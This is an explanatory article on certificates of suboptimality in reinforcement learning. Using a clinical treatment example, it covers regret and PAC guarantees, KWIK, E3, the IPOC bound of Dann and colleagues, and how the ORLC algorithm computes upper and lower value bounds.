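# Certificates of suboptimality from learning agents, and their use in deciding when to stop exploring or to trust a policy

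## The hidden performance of an agent that is still learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The agent has to act while it is still learning, so some of what it does falls short of the best it could do. A certificate of suboptimality is an upper bound on that shortfall, correct with high probability, which the agent reports before it acts. A person or another program can use the certificate to decide whether to let the agent go ahead, use a different rule instead, or end its exploration. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) formally defined the idea, with healthcare as its main example.

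Other fields use "certificate" differently. In control theory, a certificate is usually a barrier function, which proves that a system never leaves a safe region, or a Lyapunov function, which proves that it settles towards a resting point. In work on robustness, a certificate proves that a model's output stays the same under every change to its input up to a stated size. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) takes the term from PAC-Bayes theory, where a "risk certificate" is an upper bound on a trained model's expected error on new data.

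### One patient, one episode

Suppose a clinic uses a learning agent to choose treatments for a chronic illness. Each patient visits ten times. At each visit the agent observes the patient's condition on a five-step scale (the *state*) and picks one of three drugs (the *action*). The visit yields a *reward* between 0 and 1 that scores how well the patient is doing. The current state and the drug determine the probability of each possible state at the next visit. These probabilities are fixed, but the agent does not know them. This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process, and it is "tabular" when the states and actions are few enough to list.

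One patient's ten visits make up an *episode* of length $H = 10$. A *policy* is a rule that says which drug to give in each state at each visit. The agent treats patient $k$ with policy $\pi_k$ and may switch to another policy for patient $k+1$, in the light of what it has just seen. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it earns over an episode on average:

$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\right]$$

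Write $\rho^\star$ for the return of the best policy. The *suboptimality gap* for patient $k$ is then

$$\Delta_k = \rho^\star - \rho(\pi_k)$$

If the best policy earns 8 points per patient on average and the policy for patient 300 earns 6.5, that patient's gap is 1.5.

Real patients also differ before treatment starts, in ways such as age and medical history, which make up the *context* of an episode. Dann and colleagues let both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on this context, so the best achievable return and the gap can change from one patient to the next. An agent may have a good policy for common kinds of patients but a poor one for unusual patients, because it has treated few of them.

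### Why performance drops, and why nobody sees it drop

More data usually makes a supervised model better. A reinforcement learner improves less steadily because it has to explore by trying actions whose effects it does not yet know. In their introduction, Dann and colleagues write that sharp drops in performance are common, for instance when the agent starts on a new part of the state space. They do not measure how common these drops are, but the mechanism is easy to follow in a small case.

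Suppose a patient makes a single visit and receives one of two drugs, and the outcome is either cure (1) or no cure (0). Drug A has cured 280 of 400 patients and drug B 5 of 10. Many agents with proven guarantees are *optimistic*, meaning they act on the highest values still consistent with their data. With a standard 95 percent margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/(2n)}$ after $n$ patients, A's true cure rate could be as high as 77 percent and B's as high as 93 percent, so the optimistic agent gives the next patient B. If the true rates are 70 and 45 percent, that patient's gap rises from 0 to 0.25. The agent is working as designed, because ten patients are too few to rule B out.

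Such jumps can also happen late in learning. In many optimistic algorithms, the margin grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that this leads the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

The agent cannot watch its own gap while this goes on. What it observes is one patient's rewards, and their sum is a single random draw whose average is $\rho(\pi_k)$. A patient can do badly under an excellent policy or recover under a poor one. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, work out the simplest version, a biased coin: to estimate its chance of heads to within $\epsilon$, with failure probability $\delta$, it is enough to toss it

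$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

times. For a cure rate to within five percentage points at 95 percent confidence, that comes to 738 patients, all on the same policy. An agent that revises its policy after every patient never collects 738 draws from any one of them. And even a perfect estimate of $\rho(\pi_k)$ would be only half of the gap. The other half is $\rho^\star$, the return of a policy that the agent may never have run. In the clinic, with five states, ten visits and three drugs, there are $3^{50}$ deterministic policies, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$.

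### What the standard guarantees leave out

Theorists can nevertheless prove things about the whole sequence of hidden gaps. The most common quantity is *regret*, the sum of the gaps over the first $T$ episodes:

$$R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \Delta_k$$

If the clinic has a proof that regret over 1,000 patients is at most 100 points, every patient could have a gap of 0.1, or 20 patients could each lose 5 points while the other 980 get the best possible care. Dann and colleagues made this objection in 2017 with drug treatment in mind, where a few severe complications are not the same as many mild side effects. Regret bounds also grow with $T$, typically like $\sqrt{T}$, so an agent with an optimal bound can still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment available, as long as it does so less and less often.

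*PAC* ("probably approximately correct") bounds use a tolerance $\epsilon$, the largest gap the user will accept, and a failure probability $\delta$. Some limit the total number of episodes with a gap above $\epsilon$. Others guarantee that the agent will return a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after a number of episodes fixed in advance. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, prefers this second guarantee to regret for clinical trials, where nobody can assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. But the sharpest known rate that Steier reports for tabular problems is $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. For the clinic, with a tolerance of one point, that is 15,000 patients. The guarantee doesn't cover anyone treated before then. Because the number is a worst-case figure,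 an agent that found a good policy after 500 patients would also have no way to report it.

A bound on the number of bad episodes also has a flaw, because it ignores gaps smaller than $\epsilon$. An agent whose gap is, say, $0.6\epsilon$ for every patient makes no mistakes by this count. Many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they have a policy within the tolerance.

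PAC and regret guarantees also conflict. Dann and colleagues proved in 2017 that no algorithm can both have a finite PAC bound at small tolerances and keep its *expected* regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes. For example, when an agent chooses between two drugs, a finite PAC bound forces it to stop trying the worse-looking drug after finitely many patients. Occasionally, bad luck among the early patients makes the better drug look worse, and the agent then loses the same amount on every later patient. These unlucky runs have some fixed probability, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

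Their proposal, *Uniform-PAC*, counts the unlucky runs as part of the failure probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for every $\epsilon > 0$ at once, the number of episodes with a gap above $\epsilon$ must stay below a polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the problem. An agent that meets this condition converges to an optimal policy and satisfies a PAC bound at every tolerance. If the polynomial is of the usual order $1/\epsilon^2$, its regret also grows like $\sqrt{T}$, again with probability $1-\delta$. The technical change is to use margins that hold at all times simultaneously and shrink like $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/n}$, where $n$ counts only the agent's observations of the action in question, so the agent no longer retries an action it has ruled out merely because time has passed. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a result of this form for problems with a linear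 structure and deterministic dynamics, valid for all gaps above a fixed floor.

Suppose the clinic now uses a Uniform-PAC agent, and its bound guarantees with 95 percent probability that at most 50 of its 1,000 patients will get a policy more than one point short of the best. This does little to help a doctor decide whether to let the agent choose patient 620's treatment. It does not mean that this patient's risk is 5 percent, because the bad episodes may all fall on people with an unusual history, and patient 620 may be one of them. The gaps are also hidden, so after 619 patients the doctor cannot tell whether all of the bad episodes have already happened or none have. To catch every one, the doctor would have to review all 1,000 cases. A Stanford AI Lab blog post by the researchers who developed policy certificates describes this as a lack of accountability, because PAC and regret bounds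 limit how often an agent acts badly but do not show when it does.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a Uniform-PAC agent may still play a very bad policy in some late round. They propose a guarantee that limits when large gaps can occur: with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\Delta_t \le F(\delta, t)$ in every round $t$, where $F$ eventually falls as $t$ grows. The best possible rate is about $1/\sqrt{t}$. Algorithms that permanently discard an option once the data rule it out can reach this rate, but optimistic algorithms cannot, even those with near-optimal Uniform-PAC bounds. This is a disadvantage of optimism where late failures do serious harm.

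But the ceiling for each patient is set before the first one arrives. For two drugs and $\delta = 0.05$, one of the formulas that Liu and colleagues prove gives a ceiling of roughly 0.15 times a constant at patient 1,000. That ceiling stays the same even if one drug is so much better that the data make it clear by patient 100. Only something computed from the agent's own data could reflect this early result.

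### Earlier forms of self-report

The idea that an agent could judge its own performance from its data is older than policy certificates. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, built it into the algorithm E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). E3 counts how often it has tried each action in each state. A state counts as known once E3 has tried every action there often enough to estimate the rewards and transitions well. In any other state, E3 takes the action it has tried least.

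When E3 reaches a known state, it builds a model of the known states plus one extra state that represents all the others and gives no reward. It then solves two planning problems on this model, one to find the highest return available without leaving the known states and one to find the highest probability of leaving them within the planning horizon.

The answers are linked. Let $G$ be the largest total reward that any path within the horizon can earn, and suppose the best policy in the real world beats everything available inside the known states by more than $\alpha$. Then at least $\alpha$ of its expected return must come from paths that leave the known states. No path is worth more than $G$, so the best policy must leave with probability at least $\alpha/G$. With $G = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$ that is 10 percent. The argument also runs backwards, and this is the useful direction: if the agent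 computes that *no* policy would escape the known states with probability 10 percent, then its best policy inside them is within one point of optimal. It can conclude this without knowing the optimal return and without having visited every state. (Its model is only an estimate, so the actual algorithm sets aside part of the tolerance for modelling error.)

In the discounted case, where later rewards count for less than earlier ones, E3 halts at this point and outputs a policy that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is within $\epsilon$ of the best from the agent's current state. In the undiscounted case, the aim is to accumulate reward, so E3 keeps acting. When the agent halts, it in effect issues a single certificate, at a tolerance somebody chose beforehand. Until then, a user learns nothing about the policies it is running. The wait can be very long, because the number of trials that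 makes a state known grows with the fourth power of (states × horizon × $G$ / $\epsilon$). For a problem of the clinic's size, that is 500 to the fourth power, or 62.5 billion, before the remaining factors. Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to shrink their bounds and expected a practical version to do far better.

Li and colleagues isolated the ingredient that E3 shares with several later algorithms, the line between what the learner can predict accurately and what it cannot, and turned it into a learning model of its own. They called it KWIK, for "knows what it knows". An opponent picks the inputs one at a time. For each input the learner must either give a prediction within $\epsilon$ of the truth or answer "I don't know", and only after an "I don't know" does it get to observe the outcome, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the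 probability of failure must stay below $\delta$. To stop the learner from pleading ignorance for ever, there is a limit on the number of "I don't know" answers. (The 738 patients above are such a limit, for the coin.)

"Knows What It Knows: A Framework for Self-Aware Learning" opens with an example of what an agent gains by recognizing which costs its data do not determine. The agent travels repeatedly through a small network in which the cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. It starts on the middle route, which costs 13. Ordinary regression then estimates a cost of 14 for both alternatives, so the agent never tries them. A KWIK learner can work out that the data do not determine the cost of one link on the top route. It provisionally treats that cost as zero, tries the route, and finds that it costs 12.

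To learn a rule that requires several out of $n$ yes-or-no conditions to hold together, a learner that may guess need make at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner, which may not guess, may need to answer "I don't know" on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) relaxes the model by allowing some mistakes in exchange for fewer "I don't know" answers. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* discusses KWIK as one way to have a system predict human answers only where its predictions are reliable and collect training data elsewhere.

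A KWIK-style answer would help the doctor with patient 620 more than a count of bad episodes, because it concerns this patient. But it is only a yes or an "I don't know" at one threshold, chosen in advance. If the threshold is one point, a policy that might be 1.1 points short of the best gets the same "I don't know" as one that might be 9 points short, and a doctor who would accept a 2-point shortfall for a mild case cannot tell them apart. Dann and colleagues regard their 2019 framework as a kind of generalisation of KWIK in which the agent must give a number for the shortfall before every episode.

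## What a certificate promises

A number that the agent reports before every episode helps a doctor only if it is correct and gets small once the agent has learned enough. Dann and colleagues define the *IPOC bound* (for "individual policy certificates") to include both requirements. At the start of episode $k$, the agent observes the patient's context, if there is one. It then outputs the policy $\pi_k$ that it is about to run, an interval $I_k$ called the *return certificate*, and a number $\epsilon_k$ called the *optimality certificate*, which is at least as large as the interval's width.

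With probability at least $1-\delta$, two things must then be true of the whole run. All the certificates must be valid:

$$\Delta_k \le \epsilon_k \quad\text{and}\quad \rho_k(\pi_k) \in I_k \quad\text{for every } k$$

(The return $\rho_k$ now has a subscript because the same policy can earn different returns on different patients.) The certificates must also shrink, and the definition accepts either of two versions of this. The *cumulative version* limits their sum after any number of episodes $T$, and the *mistake version* limits how many of them ever exceed any threshold $\epsilon$:

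$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\epsilon_k \le F(W,T,\delta) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \#\{k : \epsilon_k > \epsilon\} \le F(W,\epsilon,\delta)$$

Here $F$ is a formula proved in advance, and $W$ stands for properties of the problem, such as the number of states and actions.

A certificate can be valid without being useful. A patient in the clinic can earn between 0 and 10 points, so no gap can exceed $H = 10$. An agent that reports $\epsilon_k = 10$ and $I_k = [0, 10]$ for every patient is never wrong, but its certificates provide no new information. The mistake version excludes this agent, because infinitely many of its certificates exceed 9. The cumulative version excludes it only if $F$ grows more slowly than $T$, since its certificates add up to $10T$. Saying that an algorithm has an IPOC bound therefore means little without the bound's formula.

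Requiring only that certificates shrink is just as useless, because an agent could report zero every time. If the certificates must also be valid, they can never be smaller than the gap, so the agent can only lower them by improving its policy and collecting enough evidence to show that the policy has improved.

The failure probability $\delta$ covers the entire run, however long it lasts. Steier restates the idea more loosely, as a number $U_t$ for episode $t$ that is at least the gap with probability $1-\delta$. Read literally, this applies the probability to each episode separately. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 patients, 50 certificates could be false on average, and a doctor who looked for the smallest certificate might well pick one of those 50. Under an IPOC bound, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the 1,000 is false, so the doctor can choose among them in any way and at any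 time. In the other 5 percent of runs, the definition guarantees nothing, and every certificate may be wrong. Steier's definition also doesn't require certificates to shrink, so the agent that always reports 10 would satisfy it. Steier discusses the rate separately, noting that the sum of Dann and colleagues' certificates tracks regret up to lower-order terms.

### Regret and PAC bounds follow

An agent with an IPOC bound automatically has the older guarantees too. For the cumulative version the proof takes one line, because every gap is at most its certificate:

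$$R(T) = \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_T \;\le\; \epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_T \;\le\; F(W,T,\delta)$$

This is a regret bound of the same size, but the certificates are visible, unlike the gaps, which makes a large practical difference.

Suppose the clinic's agent has a cumulative bound of $\sqrt{400T}$, a constant chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple. The smallest of $T$ numbers is never above their average, so

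$$\min_{k \le T}\epsilon_k \le \frac{\sqrt{400T}}{T} = \sqrt{\frac{400}{T}}$$

At $T = 1{,}600$ the right-hand side is 0.5, so the agent has issued a certificate of 0.5 or less by patient 1,600 at the latest. The doctor can look up which patient it belonged to. If it was patient 300, the doctor already had the certificate at that point.

Suppose the clinic's agent has a regret bound of $\sqrt{400T}$ but issues no certificates. After 1,600 patients the average gap is at most 0.5, so at least one of the policies was that good, but the clinic can't tell which. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a regret guarantee can still yield a PAC-style guarantee under suitable conditions. A simple method is to pick one of the past policies at random. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 20 times its average at most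 5 percent of the time. The random pick therefore has a gap of at most $0.5/0.05 = 10$ points with 95 percent probability, which the clinic already knew before it treated anyone. Lowering that bound to 0.5 requires an average gap of 0.025, which takes 640,000 patients. The clinic could instead test some of the old policies on new patients, but by the coin formula from the previous section, estimating the return of one policy to within half a point takes another 738 patients.

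The mistake version gives more, including a Uniform-PAC bound. If the gap in an episode exceeds $\epsilon$, so does the certificate. The number of episodes with a gap above $\epsilon$ is therefore at most the number of certificates above $\epsilon$, which is at most $F(W,\epsilon,\delta)$. This holds for every $\epsilon$ at once, which makes the bound Uniform-PAC. Since at most $F(W,\epsilon,\delta)$ certificates exceed $\epsilon$, at least one of the first $F(W,\epsilon,\delta)+1$ must be $\epsilon$ or smaller.

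A mistake bound implies a cumulative bound as well. The sum of the certificates is greatest if the agent issues the largest ones it is allowed as early as it can. Adding up over all thresholds gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\epsilon_k \le \int_0^H \min\{T, F(\epsilon)\}\,d\epsilon$$

Steier uses the same integral to turn a Uniform-PAC bound into a regret bound. Suppose $F(\epsilon) = 100/\epsilon^2$ and there are 1,600 patients. For thresholds below 0.25, the formula allows more than 1,600 large certificates, so $T$ is the smaller number and this part of the integral contributes $1{,}600 \times 0.25 = 400$. The part above 0.25 contributes 390, for a total of 790. For general $T$, the result is at most $2\sqrt{100T}$, which equals the $\sqrt{400T}$ in the example. The conversion weakens the guarantee. The mistake bound guarantees a certificate of 0.5 or less within 401 patients, while the cumulative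 bound derived from it guarantees this only within 1,600.

The reverse implication fails. An agent could issue a certificate of 1 for patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 for everyone else. The certificates then sum to at most $\sqrt{T}$, yet infinitely many equal 1. Dann and colleagues prove that their own algorithm behaves similarly on problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on the context.

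In their construction, in the clinic's terms, patients of kinds A and B alternate and each receives one of two drugs. Drug 1 is better for A patients and drug 2 is better for B patients, by the same fixed amount. The algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to its estimate of drug 2 for A patients. That margin shrinks when A patients take drug 2, but it also grows, very slowly, with the number of *B* patients who take it. Once the algorithm treats both kinds correctly, A patients no longer take drug 2, so the margin only grows. Eventually drug 2 looks better for A patients again, the algorithm gives it to one of them, and the cycle repeats. These mistakes recur forever with the same gap, so a valid certificate has to be at least that large each time.

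This fault comes from the margins and is probably not inherent to linear problems. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) presents Uniform-PAC algorithms for linear settings, although an algorithm can satisfy a Uniform-PAC bound without reporting any certificates.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee is a ceiling on each round's gap, fixed before the first round. If the constants in the ceiling are known and it falls to zero, the agent can output it as its optimality certificate, because it is valid with the required probability and it shrinks. The IPOC definition does not require a certificate to respond to data, though in practice that is the main reason to want one. An IPOC bound does not guarantee such a ceiling in return, since it lets the agent run a very poor policy on patient 5,000, provided that the certificate is large enough to show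 it.

### Near the best, or good enough

An agent needs to give two certificates because a policy can be close to the best available and still perform poorly. Suppose the best available treatment for an illness succeeds 40 percent of the time, and the agent certifies that its policy is within one percentage point of the best. The policy may succeed only 39 percent of the time. The optimality certificate is correct and very tight, but it doesn't help a hospital that only uses treatments that succeed at least 60 percent of the time. That hospital needs the return certificate, which bounds the success rate itself.

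Other users care about the shortfall. Dann and colleagues give the example of an agent learning a trading strategy, where the optimality certificate measures how much money the learning might be costing. A return certificate would not show this, since a strategy guaranteed to earn 5 percent may be excellent, or another strategy may earn 10 percent.

An agent can answer both users with a single interval $[l, u]$, as the Stanford AI Lab post explains. The lower end $l$ is a lower bound on the return of the current policy, and the upper end $u$ is an upper bound on the best achievable return. No policy can beat the best one, so $u$ is also an upper bound for the current policy, and $[l, u]$ serves as the return certificate. The gap can be at most $u - l$, so the width serves as the optimality certificate. (This is why the definition can ask for $\epsilon_k$ to be at least the width of $I_k$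 without making anything harder.)

Suppose the clinic's agent reports $[3.9, 4.6]$. Its policy is within 0.7 points of the best, but a doctor who requires at least 6 points has to reject it. The doctor also learns that more exploration won't help, because no policy built from these three drugs earns more than 4.6. If the agent reports $[6.5, 9.4]$ instead, the doctor can use the policy. A researcher who has to deliver a policy within one point of the best can't stop exploring yet, because the gap could be as large as 2.9.

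A certificate is only an upper bound on how far a policy falls short of optimal. A small $\epsilon_k$ therefore shows that the policy is good, but a large one may mean either that the policy is bad or that the agent has too little data to show that it is good. Dann and colleagues measured this in a simulation with 40 actions, single-step episodes and ten context features. Suppose a user steps in whenever the certificate exceeds 0.2. The true gap exceeded 0.2 in a little over 42 percent of those cases, so more than half of the interventions would have replaced a policy that was within the tolerance. Whether a user can accept that many false alarms depends on the intervention. They matter less if stepping in means giving a customer a discount than if it takes up a specialist's afternoon.

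### Which patients a certificate covers

If there are no contexts, every patient presents the agent with the same problem, so a given policy has one fixed gap. A certificate of 0.5 for the policy that the agent ran on patient 300 therefore also holds for patient 10,000, as long as the illness and the drugs stay the same. The doctor can save that policy and go back to it whenever the agent has to stop. Dann and colleagues call such an agent "anytime interruptable", since the user always has a certified policy to use and the best certificate so far never gets worse.

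The certificate remains valid for the saved policy, but the agent may do much worse on the next patient because it may explore. Dann and colleagues show this in a simulated problem with 100 actions and no contexts. The gap jumps whenever the agent retries a doubtful action, and the certificate jumps with it. A simpler warning system that checked only whether the current patient resembles earlier ones would miss all of these drops in performance, because without contexts all the patients are alike.

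When there are no contexts, a user can also combine certificates from different episodes. Suppose the interval was $[6.0, 8.9]$ for patient 300 and $[5.5, 8.2]$ for patient 900. All the intervals hold at once, so the best achievable return is at most 8.2, and the policy from patient 300 earns at least 6.0. That policy is then within 2.2 points of the best, a tighter bound than either interval gives alone (2.9 and 2.7).

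With contexts, the agent computes each certificate for the patient in front of it. It may report 0.3 for patient 620, who is fifty and otherwise healthy, and 6 for patient 621, who is eighty and has a kidney disease that the agent has seen three times. The first number contains no information about the second. The regret bound and the limit on bad episodes still hold, even if an adversary picks the patients, but there is no longer a promise of a good policy to keep. In the earlier example, a certificate of 0.5 or less will still appear within 1,600 patients, but it will apply only to the patient who received it and to others with the same context.

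Dann and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of contexts. Their problem had 10 states, 40 actions and episodes of five steps, with rewards that depended on ten context features. Four of the features were rare for the first two million episodes and then became common. The true gap rose sharply at the switch, despite the earlier experience. The certificates rose too, because the agent computes each one after it has seen the new context. The correlation between certificates and true gaps was 0.94. The test favoured the algorithm, because the simulated rewards had the linear form that it assumes.

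A patient's starting state can matter in the same way as a context. Steier defines the gap as an average over starting states. If 5 percent of patients arrive in the worst condition and the policy falls 6 points short for them but is optimal for everyone else, the average gap is only 0.3. A certificate of 0.3 would then be valid, even though the policy falls 20 times that far short for the patients in the worst condition. Dann and colleagues avoid this in their definition by assuming that every episode starts in the same state. A clinic could get the same protection by treating the patient's first measurement as part of the context.

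### The average and the single outcome

Both certificates concern the *expected* sum of rewards. If one policy gives every patient 8 points, and another gives 10 points to four patients in five and 0 to the rest, both have a return of 8, and $[7.9, 8.1]$ is a valid return certificate for either. The certificate is still correct if a patient under the second policy gets 0.

Dann and colleagues chose the expected sum because reinforcement learning agents normally maximise it, and because the total for a single episode is generally impossible to predict accurately due to chance. They suggest certificates for other quantities as future work, including the *conditional value at risk*, the average over only the worst outcomes. Over the worst tenth of patients, the first policy above averages 8 and the second averages 0, a difference the ordinary certificate cannot detect. Rare catastrophes also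 have little effect on the ordinary certificate. If one patient in a thousand has a complication and loses all 10 points, the expected return falls by at most 0.01.

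## How an agent computes its own certificate

Suppose an agent can play two slot machines, called *arms*. Each pull pays between 0 and 1, and after $n$ pulls of an arm, its observed average payout is within $1.5/\sqrt{n}$ of its true average. Arm A has paid 0.6 on average over 100 pulls, and arm B has paid 0.5 on average over 25. So A's true average is between 0.45 and 0.75, and B's is between 0.20 and 0.80.

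An optimistic agent pulls B next, because B has the higher upper bound. No arm has a mean reward above 0.80, and B's is at least 0.20, so the certificate for this pull is $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$. If the user wants to stop learning and play one arm from now on, A is the safer choice. Its mean reward is at least 0.45, so its certificate is $0.80 - 0.45 = 0.35$.

The policy an agent runs to explore and the policy it would recommend can therefore have quite different certificates, even though both certificates come from the same data. The agent pulls B because it knows little about B, and B's certificate is large for the same reason. Pulling B can also lower A's certificate. If B's average stays at 0.5, another 11 pulls of B lower its upper bound to 0.75, and A's certificate falls from 0.35 to 0.30 with no new pulls of A.

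### Upper and lower values at every visit

For a whole course of treatment in the clinic, the agent again needs an upper bound on the best achievable return and a lower bound on its own policy's return. Dann and colleagues first consider adding a separate evaluation method to an existing learner. Such methods estimate one policy's return from data that other policies collected. Many do this by reweighting past episodes, which requires the earlier policies to have chosen actions at random, but efficient learners mostly choose deterministically. These methods would also supply only the lower bound, because getting the upper bound the same way would require the agent to evaluate all $3^{50}$ policies.

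An optimistic algorithm already computes an upper bound on the best possible return to choose its actions. It can use the same model to compute a lower bound on its policy's return with little extra computation. Dann and colleagues' algorithm for tabular problems, ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates"), computes both bounds before each episode, such as the treatment of a new patient.

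It starts by updating its model. For each state $s$ and drug $a$, it counts the number of times $n(s,a)$ it has given that drug in that state. It also records the average reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and the fraction of cases $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ in which the patient's next state was $s'$. It pools the data from all ten visits because ORLC assumes that a drug works the same way at every visit.

ORLC then works backwards from the last visit. After visit $H$ there is nothing left to earn, so the upper value $\overline V_{H+1}$ and the lower value $\underline V_{H+1}$ are both zero. For $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$ it computes

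$$\overline Q_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\overline V_{h+1}(s') + \psi_h(s,a)$$

$$\underline Q_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\underline V_{h+1}(s') - \psi_h(s,a)$$

The *confidence width* $\psi_h$ allows for errors in the model. ORLC also limits both values to between zero and $H-h+1$, the most that a patient can still earn.

In each state, the policy $\pi_k$ prescribes the drug with the highest upper value $\overline Q_h$. The upper and lower values of *that drug* become $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$. Another drug may have a higher lower value, as arm A did, but the certificate has to describe the policy that the agent is about to run. When the recursion reaches the first visit, ORLC reports

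$$I_k = [\underline V_1(s_1),\ \overline V_1(s_1)], \qquad \epsilon_k = \overline V_1(s_1) - \underline V_1(s_1)$$

It then treats the patient, adds the ten new observations to its counts and starts again.

A course of two visits shows how the uncertainty adds up. Suppose that at the second visit the chosen drug is worth between 0.7 and 0.9 to a patient in good condition and between 0.2 and 0.4 to a patient in poor condition. At the first visit, the chosen drug has an average reward of 0.5, leads to good condition in 60 percent of cases and has a confidence width of 0.15. Then

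$$\overline V_1 = 0.5 + 0.6(0.9) + 0.4(0.4) + 0.15 = 1.35$$

$$\underline V_1 = 0.5 + 0.6(0.7) + 0.4(0.2) - 0.15 = 0.85$$

The certificate is 0.50, the sum of 0.30, which is twice the width at the first visit, and 0.20, which is the average uncertainty carried back from the second visit. A large certificate can therefore come from a state the patient has not reached yet, if the patient is likely to reach it and the agent knows little about it.

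In its simpler form, ORLC uses the width

$$\psi_h = \left(1+\sqrt{12}\,\sigma_{\hat P}(\overline V_{h+1})\right)\phi(n) + 45SH^2\phi(n)^2 + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\left(\overline V_{h+1}(s')-\underline V_{h+1}(s')\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\hat P}$ is the standard deviation across the possible next states, and

$$\phi(n) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{0.52}{n}\left(1.4\ln\ln\max(e,n) + \ln\frac{26SA(H+1+S)}{\delta}\right)}\right\}$$

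The factor $\phi(n)$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. Like the Uniform-PAC margins, it depends only on the agent's observations of that one drug in that one state, and it holds for every $n$ at once. To make all its estimates hold together, ORLC divides the failure probability among separate statements, about 1,110 for the clinic. This increases $\phi(n)$ only modestly, because $\phi(n)$ depends on the number of statements only through a logarithm.

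The constant 45 is a bigger problem, because $45SH^2$ is 22,500 in the clinic. With $\delta = 0.05$, the middle term of $\psi_h$ stays above one point until the agent has given the same drug in the same state about 178,000 times, which takes at least 17,800 patients at ten visits each. Dann and colleagues therefore also give a version that computes several valid widths and uses the smallest. At 178,000 observations, this version's width at the first visit is at most 0.07 for the upper value and 0.28 for the lower. Both versions have the same theoretical guarantee, but only the second would be sensible in practice.

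### Judging a policy with the data that produced it

The lower value is harder to justify than the upper one, because the agent uses the same data to choose its policy and to evaluate it. Suppose 20 drugs each cure half of all patients, and a clinic tries each on ten people. The chance that at least one drug will cure eight or more is about two in three. A confidence interval that is valid for a drug chosen in advance is too optimistic for the drug that did best in the trial.

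In ORLC, the difficulty comes from the future value. The agent has to estimate how far $\hat P V^{\pi_k}$ is from $P V^{\pi_k}$, where $P$ is the true transition distribution and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the value of the current policy at the next visit. For a fixed function $V$, this is the ordinary problem of estimating how far a sample average is from its mean. But $V^{\pi_k}$ is not fixed, because $\pi_k$ depends on the same past patients' data that determined $\hat P$.

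The usual solution is to bound the error of the whole distribution $\hat P$, so that the result holds for any value function. One way is to require the estimated probability of every set of next states to be accurate. The width grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of sets, so having $2^S$ sets adds a factor of $\sqrt S$. Since widths shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, the agent needs $S$ times as much data to compensate. That may be tolerable with the clinic's five states, but not with 10,000.

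ORLC avoids most of this cost by comparing its policy with the best one. The value $V^\star$ of the best policy is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the data. The error splits into two parts:

$$(\hat P - P)V^{\pi_k} = (\hat P - P)V^\star - (\hat P - P)(V^\star - V^{\pi_k})$$

The part with $V^\star$ involves a fixed function, so an ordinary bound without $\sqrt S$ is enough. The other part is the product of the model's error and the policy's shortfall, both of which shrink as the agent learns. The agent can also bound the shortfall $V^\star - V^{\pi_k}$ at the next visit by $\overline V_{h+1} - \underline V_{h+1}$, which it has already computed. The proof works backwards from the end, where the bounds hold trivially after the last visit, so each earlier visit relies only on bounds already proved for the visits after it.

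The last two terms of $\psi_h$ come largely from this product. Each estimated probability $\hat P(s')$ is off by at most about $2\phi\sqrt{\hat P(s')}$. If a next state is common enough that $\sqrt{\hat P(s')} \ge 2H\phi$, this error is at most $\hat P(s')/H$, and all such states together add at most $1/H$ times the average uncertainty at the next visit. For a rarer state, the error is below $4H\phi^2$. There are at most $S$ of these states, and the uncertainty at each is at most $H$ points, so together they add no more than $4SH^2\phi^2$. The number of states still appears, but it now multiplies $\phi^2$, which shrinks like $1/n$.

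The $1/H$ term compounds at each visit, and because the certificate includes the width twice, the uncertainty grows by a factor of up to $1 + 2/H$ each time. With $H = 10$, the growth over ten visits is at most $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$. For any horizon $H$, the growth over $H$ visits stays below $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

This method requires the policy to be close to optimal. If a doctor used the same records to write a different treatment plan, the plan's shortfall might be large, and the agent's certificates could not bound it. An evaluator would then have to use the wider interval with $\sqrt S$ or collect new data.

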